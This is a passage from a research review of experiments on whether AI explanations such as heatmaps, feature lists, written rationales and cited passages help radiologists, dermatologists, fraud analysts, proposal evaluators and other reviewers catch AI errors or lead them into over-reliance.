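|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on faulty and faultless cases, so people can't score well by always choosing the more common answer. Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy in both groups, but only the factory workers became better at catching the AI's errors. The radiologists overruled fewer of those errors, though the difference of about seven points may be due to chance.

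The factory result is strong evidence against the idea that explanations always make people less likely to notice AI mistakes. The heatmap didn't slow the workers down either. They took about five seconds per product with or without it. One likely reason for their success is that they could quickly compare a highlighted component with a reference image of a faultless product to see whether it was missing or damaged. There is no such easy check for a faint shadow on a lung, and highlighting the shadow may make it look more suspicious.

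Heatmaps may have distracted the radiologists even though their detection rate didn't change. The AI alone found only 71.4% of the lesions, so the radiologists were clearly looking beyond its advice. But heatmaps could have helped them find lesions the AI detected and made them miss more of the others, leaving the total the same. A fair test would report results for the two groups of lesions separately. In the mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues, heatmaps reduced the harm from altered AI ratings, so the radiology evidence is mixed.

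In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024; final version 2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues recorded where 76 dermatologists looked while judging 16 images of moles and melanomas, first with the AI's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. The explanation was close to a very brief rationale. It highlighted a region and named a feature in a short sentence, such as radial lines at the edge of the lesion. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same, and experience didn't predict who improved.

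Dermatologists always reviewed the images without explanations first and then with them, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same images twice. Their eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, averaging 19.6 against 14.2 without explanations and 22.7 against 16.7 with them. Disagreement was thus still associated with closer looking when explanations were present, but the figures don't establish whether closer looking led to disagreement or doubt led to closer looking. Dermatologists who disagreed with the AI also weren't necessarily right.

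### Professional fraud analysts

Fraud review is a useful test because fraud is uncommon in real work and the analysts are professionals. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, worked with an online retailer whose software approved low-risk purchases and declined high-risk ones. Three analysts reviewed the uncertain cases, about 15% of which were fraudulent. They could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

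The analysts first worked from the transaction data alone, then with the AI's risk score, and then with the score plus one of three types of explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that most affected the score, coloured to show whether they pointed towards fraud. As a control, the researchers also tested explanations made of randomly chosen features and of irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp. Each condition had 500 transactions.

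| Information shown | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases wrongly declined | Purchases approved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 71.7% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 80.8% | 51 seconds |
| With real explanations (three types) | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% | 81.7–85.2% | 58–67 seconds |
| With random features | 38.7% | 10.0% | 85.5% | 56 seconds |
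| With irrelevant features | 29.9% | 9.5% | 85.8% | 62 seconds |

At first sight, these results fit the concern that rationales make reviewers miss more rare failures. The score alone did not change the share of frauds the analysts caught, but when explanations were added, the share was about ten percentage points lower. Analysts were also at least ten percentage points more likely to say they were sure of a decision when they saw the real explanations.

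But each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and Amarasinghe and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in detection between the score condition and the explanation conditions. Two of the three types of explanation slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per transaction without reducing the money lost to wrong decisions.

The order of the conditions is also a problem, because all three analysts went through the stages in the same sequence. They approved more purchases as the study went on, including when the explanations were meaningless. They may have become more lenient with time, or they may have responded to the mere presence of an explanation. Either would look like a higher threshold, even if the content of the explanations hid nothing.

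An earlier study of the same three analysts reported that explanations improved accuracy. It used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases and weighted every mistake equally, whatever the value of the purchase. The later study also differed in several other ways, so the different result can't be attributed to the prevalence of fraud alone. Still, explanations that seem helpful when half the cases are fraudulent may not help at the fraud rate analysts see in their work.

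## Experiments with written AI rationales outside medicine

Heatmaps and lists of features show a reviewer where to look, while a written rationale also gives reasons for an answer. Several experiments outside medicine have compared AI answers with and without a written rationale. People who read the rationale tended to follow the AI more often without making better decisions. They may also have caught fewer of the AI's errors, but this is less certain. Few participants had the kind of trained intuition that a rationale might displace.

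### Screening innovation proposals

The most relevant field experiment took place at MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for projects with a social purpose. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes how 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals for improving access to health care. The evaluators used standard criteria to decide whether each proposal was good enough for the next round.

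Each evaluator worked under two conditions, chosen at random from three: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and that recommendation with a written rationale. The recommendation-only condition makes it possible to isolate the effect of the rationale.

The researchers have revised their paper several times. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the latest version, the AI's recommendation improved decision quality when shown alone but not when shown with a rationale. Evaluators who read rationales made fewer correct overrides, which the paper calls "productive overrides". They were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, even when the advice was wrong. As a result, they rejected substantially more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance.

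Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by a technology services company, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not its recommendation came with a rationale, compared with 54% when they couldn't see the recommendation. The rationales therefore can't have raised overall agreement by much, and their main effect was on rejections. Evaluators who read them wrongly rejected more proposals but also wrongly approved fewer. A stricter threshold for approval would produce this pattern even if evaluators were just as good at telling strong proposals from weak ones.

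The researchers attribute the effect partly to negativity bias, the tendency to weigh bad news more heavily than good. Rejecting a proposal is also easier to justify under uncertainty, and reviewers can use the rationale as their justification. The researchers suggest that rationales might suit fraud detection or quality control, where caution is often more valuable. However, the fraud analysts in the retailer study approved more purchases after explanations appeared, so explanations don't always make people stricter.

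The 2025 version was more favourable to rationales. Both AI conditions beat unaided screening, although the rationale added nothing to the bare recommendation. It also reported tentative evidence that rationales led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. Both versions appear to describe the same experiment, so the change presumably comes from the analysis, which is a reason for caution about the stronger claim. In both versions, rationales made evaluators more compliant without improving their decisions.

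### Judgement and checking

An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), separated objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts, from subjective criteria, which depended on their judgement. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, a rationale did not significantly change how often evaluators followed the recommendation. When the grounds were subjective, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale.

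This is roughly what we would expect if the text displaced people's intuition, because it had the most effect where they had to rely on their own sense of a proposal. But they may also have been responding reasonably, by giving more weight to somebody else's argument when no fact could settle the question.

The researchers also tracked evaluators' mouse clicks. When the AI failed a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override it, particularly if they saw a rationale. A specific factual claim gives a sceptical reader something to check and refute. When the grounds were subjective, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to agree with the AI, particularly if they saw only its verdict. But the study did not assign evaluators to click more or less, so those who already doubted the AI may have clicked around to find grounds for overruling it, as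 Lane and colleagues acknowledge.

In the latest version, the researchers conclude that rationales reduced correct overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". In the 2025 version, they had found that evaluators were more likely to agree when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across criteria, as Kahneman's account of confidence would predict.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) provides more direct evidence about attention, from an eye-tracking study of software that helps plan nurses' shifts. Participants looked more at the AI's explanations and less at the shift plan that its advice was about, which suggests that they read the explanations instead of checking the advice themselves. Yet they accepted about as much advice as they did without explanations, and their confidence did not change significantly. Explanations can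 apparently redirect attention without changing most decisions. The harm might appear only when the plan contains an unusual problem that the explanation omits, and such cases would barely affect the average acceptance rate.

### Are unconventional proposals anomalies?

Nobody could know which proposals would succeed, so the experiment used four experts' judgments as the benchmark. A correct override therefore means that an evaluator disagreed with the AI and agreed with the panel. This is a sensible standard for a first round of screening, which aims to pass on whatever deserves a closer look, but it is weaker for judging originality. If the experts shared the AI's bias toward familiar ideas, the benchmark would have counted an evaluator who recognized the merit of an unusual proposal as wrong.

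Unconventional proposals resemble anomalies in that they depart from the usual pattern, and an AI that applies standard criteria may undervalue them for that reason. But their strangeness is usually obvious. The evaluator has to decide whether it is a strength or a weakness, whereas a radiologist may have to notice a faint sign that something is wrong.

There is also little reason to think the evaluators had reliable intuitions about such proposals, since people who screen early-stage ideas rarely learn what happened to the ones they rejected. Evaluators who saw only the AI's verdict agreed with the panel more often than those who worked unaided. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a rationale can suppress useful disagreement, but weak evidence that it suppresses trained recognition.

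The small number of proposals is a further limitation. The 3,002 decisions covered only 48 proposals, an average of about 63 decisions each, and the AI can have wrongly rejected only some of the 48. One very persuasive rationale for rejecting a good proposal could produce dozens of mistakes. Adding evaluators would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the small number of different AI errors.

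### More reliance on right and wrong advice

Tasks with known answers don't need a panel. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online for *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half used a table of facts to predict whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 67–76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

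One group saw only the prediction. The other three also read a rationale that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The text appeared word by word to encourage people to read it, and they could answer only after all of it had appeared. After each of the 20 test cases, participants learned whether their answer was right.

The researchers had predicted that more persuasive rationales would make people less accurate. They found no significant difference in accuracy among the four groups, but people who read rationales followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Unplanned analyses suggested that the more persuasive rationales may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

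People can follow an AI more often without a detectable change in their accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and a rationale makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 3.5 points of overall accuracy from the cases it gets right and lose 1.5 points from the others. The net gain of 2 points would be easy to miss in an experiment of this size.

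If the AI were right 98% of the time, the same change in behaviour would raise accuracy by 4.8 points. Experiments with error-prone AI systems can therefore understate how much a rationale will seem to help in practice.

Good writing does little to protect reviewers from an AI's errors. Language models can produce explanations that score highly on plausibility and coherence, but *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes such explanations as "trust heuristics rather than decision aids". A fixed paragraph may be a mild form of persuasion compared with an AI that can reply. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes cases in which professionals questioned an AI's output and the AI argued harder for its answer.

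Another recent experiment, by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues, seemed to show a much larger effect on error detection, but the researchers' August 2026 revision of their paper reports that the differences among the four forms of support they compared were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right. In the first version of their paper, the researchers called this kind of result a "persuasion paradox". In the revision, they conclude that no single form of support works for every task.

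People who see a probability, rather than a verdict alone, can also use it to judge which answers to doubt. Even a reliable difference between the two groups would therefore not show that the explanation did any harm, because the explanation group might only have lacked a useful warning.

Explanations sometimes make people more likely to overrule an AI. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions about which borrowers would default. They were more likely to override the AI's recommendation when an explanation revealed that it had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White. These overrides went against the most profitable choice, so participants were objecting to the AI's grounds rather than correcting its errors. In a second experiment, however, explanations improved accuracy by complementing information that participants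 already had. Expert reviewers often have such information, so a rationale that makes the AI's grounds explicit could help them see what it failed to consider.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

Reviewers can use a rationale to catch an error only if they notice what is wrong with the rationale. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 online workers. Each worker saw one image and a short text about a social situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

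The researchers had an AI write sound reasoning for each of 400 situations, then planted errors in some of it. These errors were omissions of an important premise or step, contradictions within the reasoning, and hallucinated details that were not in the image or the text. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system with similar judgements.

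| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Sensitivity, d′ | Agreement with verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | About 0.7 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | About 1.5 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | About 1.4 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The d′ values suggest that people were about half as sensitive to omissions as to the other two kinds of error. They are only a rough guide, because calculating them meant using the 15.5% as the false-alarm rate and pooling people who each judged a single case.

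Participants who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system nearly as much as those who read sound reasoning. Participants who reported an error trusted the system much less. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the participant missed the error and gave a high rating for agreement or trust. That was about twice the share for either of the other two types of error.

Omissions matter most for anomalies because a rationale can misrepresent an unusual case without containing a false sentence, for example by listing only the features that a rare disease shares with a common one. A contradiction or an invented detail is on the page for the reader to object to, but to notice an omission, the reader has to know what should have been there or go back to the case and look. In the fault-tree study, even car mechanics gave too little weight to causes of failure that were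 missing from a diagram.

Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common kind of error in untampered reasoning from six AI models. The same models had trouble finding planted omissions, so using a second AI to check the first is not a complete solution. The models caught 31% of omissions when asked generally to look for errors, and 79%, with no more false alarms, when the prompt described the three kinds of error. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised the rate to 90%, but the models then raised false alarms on half the sound reasoning. The researchers did not test whether more specific prompts would also help people.

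Readers may have missed some omissions because they thought the missing step was too obvious to state, as people often do in ordinary conversation, and not because they were inattentive. The 39.4% figure also does not estimate how often a specialist would overlook a missing clinical sign, because a missing step in an argument is different from a missing fact about a case. The two can coincide, as when the reasoning ignores a detail in the image.

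The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. When it used words such as "definitely" and "obviously", 40.5% of participants said it contained an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for tentative wording. Agreement and trust barely changed. These percentages seem to include responses to sound reasoning, because they are too low to be averages for flawed reasoning alone. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report an error without making them worse at detecting one. The drop was largest for omissions, but reduced willingness to report errors could also explain that, because it has the most effect when people are undecided.

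Every participant read some reasoning, so the study can't show whether people would have judged the AI's verdicts better without it. Participants knew from the question that there might be an error, and each judged only one case, so they had no time to become complacent. Both conditions made errors easier to detect than they would be at work. The subject made errors harder to detect, because people disagree about what is morally acceptable and have no outside answer to check.

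### How people come to overrule an AI

Counting how often people overrule an AI doesn't show why they do it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help. The participants described three ways they came to overrule the AI.

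Some people overrode the AI because they had a strong feeling about the answer. Others lost faith in a prediction when its explanation relied on facts they didn't think mattered. People also overrode predictions in the kinds of cases they thought AI systems handled badly.

Reviewers who see only the AI's verdict can still use the first and third of these ways. An explanation adds the second, because it shows what the AI relied on. It might also weaken the first, if reviewers read it before forming a view or abandon their view because of it. Whether a rationale helps them catch errors depends on which effect is larger. Experts with tacit skill have more to lose than most people, because only the first way doesn't require them to put anything into words.

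Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations scored each fact by how much it contributed to the prediction. They did not improve people's decisions compared with having no AI, and people relied more on wrong predictions. Example-based explanations showed two similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. With these, people relied less on wrong predictions, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

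The researchers thought that examples interfered less with how people form intuitions, because a person could look at the past cases and draw a conclusion without first having to accept or reject the AI's account of which facts mattered. The examples could also help in a way that had little to do with intuition. They included the true answers, so a person could see when the AI had been wrong about a similar case and had good reason to doubt it now.

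The accuracy results are exploratory because the experiment had only 26 participants, and Chen and colleagues cite a study in which examples did less than feature-based explanations to promote appropriate reliance. Neither examples nor feature-based explanations are written arguments. Still, the experiment suggests that the form of an explanation affects how much room it leaves for a person's own judgement, so results for one form may not apply to another.

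### Participants with little to displace

The experiments by Lane, Marusich, Park, Chen and their colleagues had 1,374 participants in all. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that required no special expertise, and most of their participants knew a good deal about machine learning but had no particular skill at guessing incomes. Their definition of intuition includes any belief or rule of thumb a person brings to a decision. Marusich's and Park's teams both recruited from the general pool of online workers.

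Only Lane and colleagues' experiment included a group of experts, who made up 72 of the 228 evaluators. They were counted as experts because they were employees, reviewers or financial sponsors of MIT Solve. In the 2024 analysis, rationales affected them much as they affected the other 156 evaluators. Expertise may offer no protection against a persuasive rationale, or affiliation with MIT Solve may be a poor measure of skill at picking proposals, especially for sponsors.

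None of the four experiments was designed to measure how suspicious people were of a case before and after they read the rationale. The researchers therefore could not tell whether people who raised no doubts had lost them after reading the rationale or still had them but didn't mention them. People without trained intuition for the task may not have had any doubts in the first place.

Results from lay people may understate the danger to experts, who have more tacit skill that a rationale could displace, or overstate it, because experts know enough to reject a bad argument. In a study of skin images, according to DHInsights, AI explanations convinced people without clinical knowledge, but trained clinicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement.

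## Experiments with written AI rationales in medicine

The best evidence that rationales help experts comes from medicine, where radiologists diagnosed more accurately with a step-by-step rationale than with a short answer. However, they still followed wrong advice about as often as colleagues who saw the short answer. In other experiments, rationales made medical students and members of the public more likely to follow wrong AI advice. The effect on experienced specialists is less clear, because none of these experiments combined such specialists, rare AI errors, and a condition in which participants saw only the AI's verdict.

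### Radiologists who did better with reasons

Spitzer and colleagues took their 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis. The language model GPT-4 supplied the advice. Radiologists who read a step-by-step rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who read a short answer (0.3 to 14.2).

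This seriously challenges the idea that rationales weaken expert judgement. The radiologists averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience, and specialists judging cases from their own field also did better with a rationale than without AI. Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise when the AI is wrong, but their figures don't show this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the short answer.

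| Advice shown | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists followed correct advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five diagnoses (first on the list) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The ranges cover cases where the AI's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. Compared with the short answer, the rationale seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses but no more willing to reject incorrect ones.

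The AI also got one more case right out of 20 with step-by-step prompting. That case would add 4.6 points to the radiologists' average if about 92% of them got it right with correct advice and all of them would have missed it otherwise. It probably added less, because some radiologists would have found the right diagnosis despite wrong advice. Better advice could therefore explain a good part of the 7.2 points, but probably not all.

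The rationale's advantage over the short answer remained after one statistical adjustment for the AI's correctness, but other checks gave weaker evidence for it. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the estimated advantage was 7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9. In cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats, radiologists were correct 94.0% of the time with the rationale and 89.6% with the short answer, which was not a significant difference.

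Spitzer and colleagues point out that this last check leaves out the cases where the advice mattered most. It also provides little evidence about how well radiologists catch the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the list of diagnoses usually followed wrong advice, yet they got 95.8% of the matched cases right, so the AI must have been right in nearly all of them.

The comparison on wrong advice is weak because the AI made only four errors with the rationale and five with the short answer. A few unusually convincing errors could hide a moderate effect in either direction. The researchers also excluded the hardest cases, including very rare diagnoses known only from case reports. An expert's sense that something doesn't fit might matter most in cases like these.

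### A list without the right answer

The list of five diagnoses was meant to encourage doctors to consider alternatives, but it produced the worst results when the advice was wrong. One case suggests why. A 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for several years came to an emergency department with pain and inflammation in that eye. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver. She had a melanoma of the eye that had spread.

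The short answer and the step-by-step rationale both mentioned melanoma, but the list did not. It offered metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumour, orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis, with a few lines of argument about each. A reader could easily have taken such a varied list to be complete.

The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. The correct diagnosis was second in three of those cases and missing from the list in the other four. Spitzer and colleagues relate the result to the fault-tree experiments and suggest that doctors who see five diagnoses become less likely to think of a sixth.

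A lack of reasons can't explain the result, because the lists averaged 209 words, slightly more than the step-by-step rationales, and often gave evidence against the less likely options. Reading about alternatives may be different from thinking of them. The doctors in Mamede's studies, who did better on difficult cases, had to come up with the alternatives themselves. The comparison is not perfectly fair to the list, though, because its seven wrong answers included cases that the AI got right in the other formats, and those mistakes may have been harder to spot.

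### Skin images and untrained eyes

Radiologists in the Spitzer trial read a description of each patient, so part of the evidence was already in words. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed people only photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in August 2026.

Participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence in one of four formats: alone (the verdict-only condition), with a heatmap, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with a written rationale. One AI model made the predictions and another, GPT-4V, wrote the rationales, so the rationales could not be a record of how the first model reached its answers.

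In one experiment, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was wrong about two of them. On average, AI advice raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%.

| Format | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
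| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written rationale helped people most overall but harmed them most when the AI was wrong. The prediction alone accounted for about two-thirds of that harm. The extra loss from the rationale was 6.5 points in the raw figures and 4.8 points after adjustment (interval 0.3 to 9.3), so this extra loss is probably real but could be small.

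One mistake shows how a rationale can mislead people who check it. The AI labelled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma and gave the rationale, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but this type of mole can also be asymmetric. Someone who checked the photograph could confirm the description and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

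### Doctors with little accuracy to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, drawn from a pool of 34 skin conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Unlike the public's accuracy, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever format they saw. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, describes this as clinicians catching the AI's errors.

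But the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had very few correct answers to abandon. Each physician saw an average of 2.5 images that the AI got wrong, or about 380 across all physicians. At that accuracy, they would have diagnosed only about 44 of these correctly without AI, or 11 for each format. Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

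The physicians also ignored a lot of good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, and the correct diagnosis was among their three answers in about 60%. They would have done much better by copying the AI. People who are generally reluctant to follow an AI will reject some of its bad advice even if they can't tell it from good advice. In signal detection terms, the results could reflect a low threshold for rejecting advice without any special sensitivity to errors.

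It isn't clear whether the rationales themselves affected physicians' accuracy. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written rationale, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% interval from 20.7 points worse with the rationale to 4.4 points better). Zewe's statement that clinicians did best with only a prediction is true of the averages, but it doesn't establish that rationales hurt.

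Rationales may also have made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. With a rationale, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.49), whereas without AI there was little relationship (0.08). This would give doctors a better idea of when to ask for a second opinion, even if the rationale didn't improve their first answer.

### Does expertise protect people?

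To compare people with different training, Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students on the same images as the physicians. They classified participants as "deferential" if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. Students were about 7 percentage points more likely than physicians to be deferential (interval 0.4 to 13.0).

On this measure, physicians can count as deferential because they followed the AI or because they were unable to do the task. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of being right about each image. If the AI gets two images wrong, there is a 78% chance that the physician will also get both wrong and count as deferential. Students may therefore have scored higher on deference because they knew less dermatology. The same problem also affects the study's finding that deferential physicians had been less accurate before they saw any advice.

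The measure works better for the public's easier task, because people who were right about 70% of the time without AI would have only about a 9% chance of missing two images in a row. Even on that task, deferential participants had lower unaided accuracy (65.8% versus 72.5%), but some of that gap could come from how the researchers defined the groups.

A mammography study gives better evidence that experience reduces the harm from bad advice but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The advice was only a category on a standard scale, so an AI can mislead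 specialists without giving them a written rationale.

### When the rationale comes first

If a rationale displaces a doctor's first impression, it should do more harm when the doctor reads it before forming an impression. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of two orders. Some answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and answered again. Others saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

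In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, lead researcher Orson Xu says that rationales presented first "produced particularly strong deference" even among physicians. In the raw data, the share of physicians who deferred was 19 percentage points higher when the rationale came first. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the gap was 12.1 points, with an interval from −4.4 to 28.6 (p = 0.150). An effect of that size would matter in practice, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

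The pattern across formats is what the displacement theory predicts. Among physicians who saw only the AI's prediction, order made almost no difference to the share who were deferential. But the effect of order did not differ significantly between the two formats either (p = 0.306), and the measure still mixes deference with low skill. Among the public, putting the advice first raised the deferential share by an average of 8.4 points, which was also not significant.

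The accuracy of the second answer also differed little between the two orders, by half a point among the public and two points among physicians, and neither difference was significant. These averages include many cases in which the AI was right, so they could hide an effect on the few in which it was wrong. The experiment suggests that the effect of order is worth testing in a larger trial, but it does not establish that reading the rationale first made physicians worse at catching mistakes.

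### Prescribing with and without reasons

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest comparison of AI advice with and without reasons. The experiment took place in Wuhan, China, with 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years. For each of 15 written cases, students divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right choice. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, and divided the points again. They earned more money for accurate answers.

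The researchers randomly assigned students to receive AI advice with or without reasons. They also varied whether the AI recommended one drug or gave probabilities for two. For example, for a man with a previous heart attack, the AI gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being right and fenofibrate 30%. In the version with reasons, the AI discussed his cholesterol and triglyceride results and the case for each drug.

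Accuracy here means the average number of points that students gave to the correct drug. Adding reasons raised accuracy from 87.4 to 93.7 when the AI was right and lowered it from 14.3 to 9.4 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, adding reasons would improve students' average accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time.

The effect depended heavily on what the student had thought at first.

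| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Final accuracy without reasons | Final accuracy with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

When the student was right and the AI was wrong, the AI's reasons lowered accuracy by 14.4 points. Organisations most need a human reviewer in these cases. The verdict alone had probably lowered accuracy even more, since students who first chose the correct answer gave it an average of only 35.7 points after seeing the AI's verdict without any reasons.

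All the students recorded their own judgement before they saw the advice, so the rationales can't have caused this loss by stopping them from forming one. The students also had no image or patient to examine. More likely, the rationales persuaded them to give up a view they already held. The result is therefore strong evidence that rationales can increase over-reliance, but it provides little evidence on whether they interfere with recognition.

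Reasons also made students more certain when the AI was wrong. On a scale from 0.2 (equal points for every drug) to 1 (all points on one drug), their average certainty rose from 0.84 to 0.89. This fits Kahneman's view that a coherent story increases confidence whether or not it is true. Khanna and colleagues explain their results with a model that assumes the AI's explanations are equally persuasive when it is right and when it is wrong. They did not ask doctors to rate the explanations to test this assumption.

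Their conclusion that giving probabilities made the harm from reasons worse is less certain. On cases the AI got wrong, reasons lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when the AI gave probabilities and by 3.1 points when it recommended a single drug. Only the first effect was significant, and the margins of error are wide enough that the two could be equal. The single-drug recommendation is the closest match to a verdict-only condition, and the study hasn't shown that adding reasons to it did any harm.

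The researchers also report that reasons did the most harm to capable but unsure students. When the AI was wrong, these students' accuracy was 22.4 without reasons and 10.0 with them. This would be worrying if it held for practising doctors, because a doctor who correctly doubts the AI but can't say why may also feel unsure. But the finding was exploratory, and a direct test showed no significant difference between more and less capable students in how much the reasons hurt them.

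### Citations that seem to support an error

An AI can also justify its answer by citing published evidence. Tirtha Chanda, who led the eye-tracking study of melanoma diagnosis, later tested this with Wies and other colleagues in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, the physicians saw the AI's choice with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own.

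The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. The results depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported the AI.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: changed to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
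| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The difference between 92.0% and 34.8% is too large to be due to chance, even with so few cases. But the researchers didn't randomly assign which passages would seem supportive. A physician who was already losing confidence in an answer may have been more inclined to see support for the AI. Some questions may also have been confusing enough to make both the wrong answer and the passage look convincing. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

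The physicians' reliance on the passages was mostly sensible. In 144 disagreements, either the physician or the AI was right and a passage seemed to support the AI. The AI was right in 121 of them. When physicians changed their answers in these cases, they gained 93 correct answers and lost 15. Both the gains and the losses came from trusting the AI when a passage seemed to support it, so removing the citations might prevent some of the losses but also many more of the gains.

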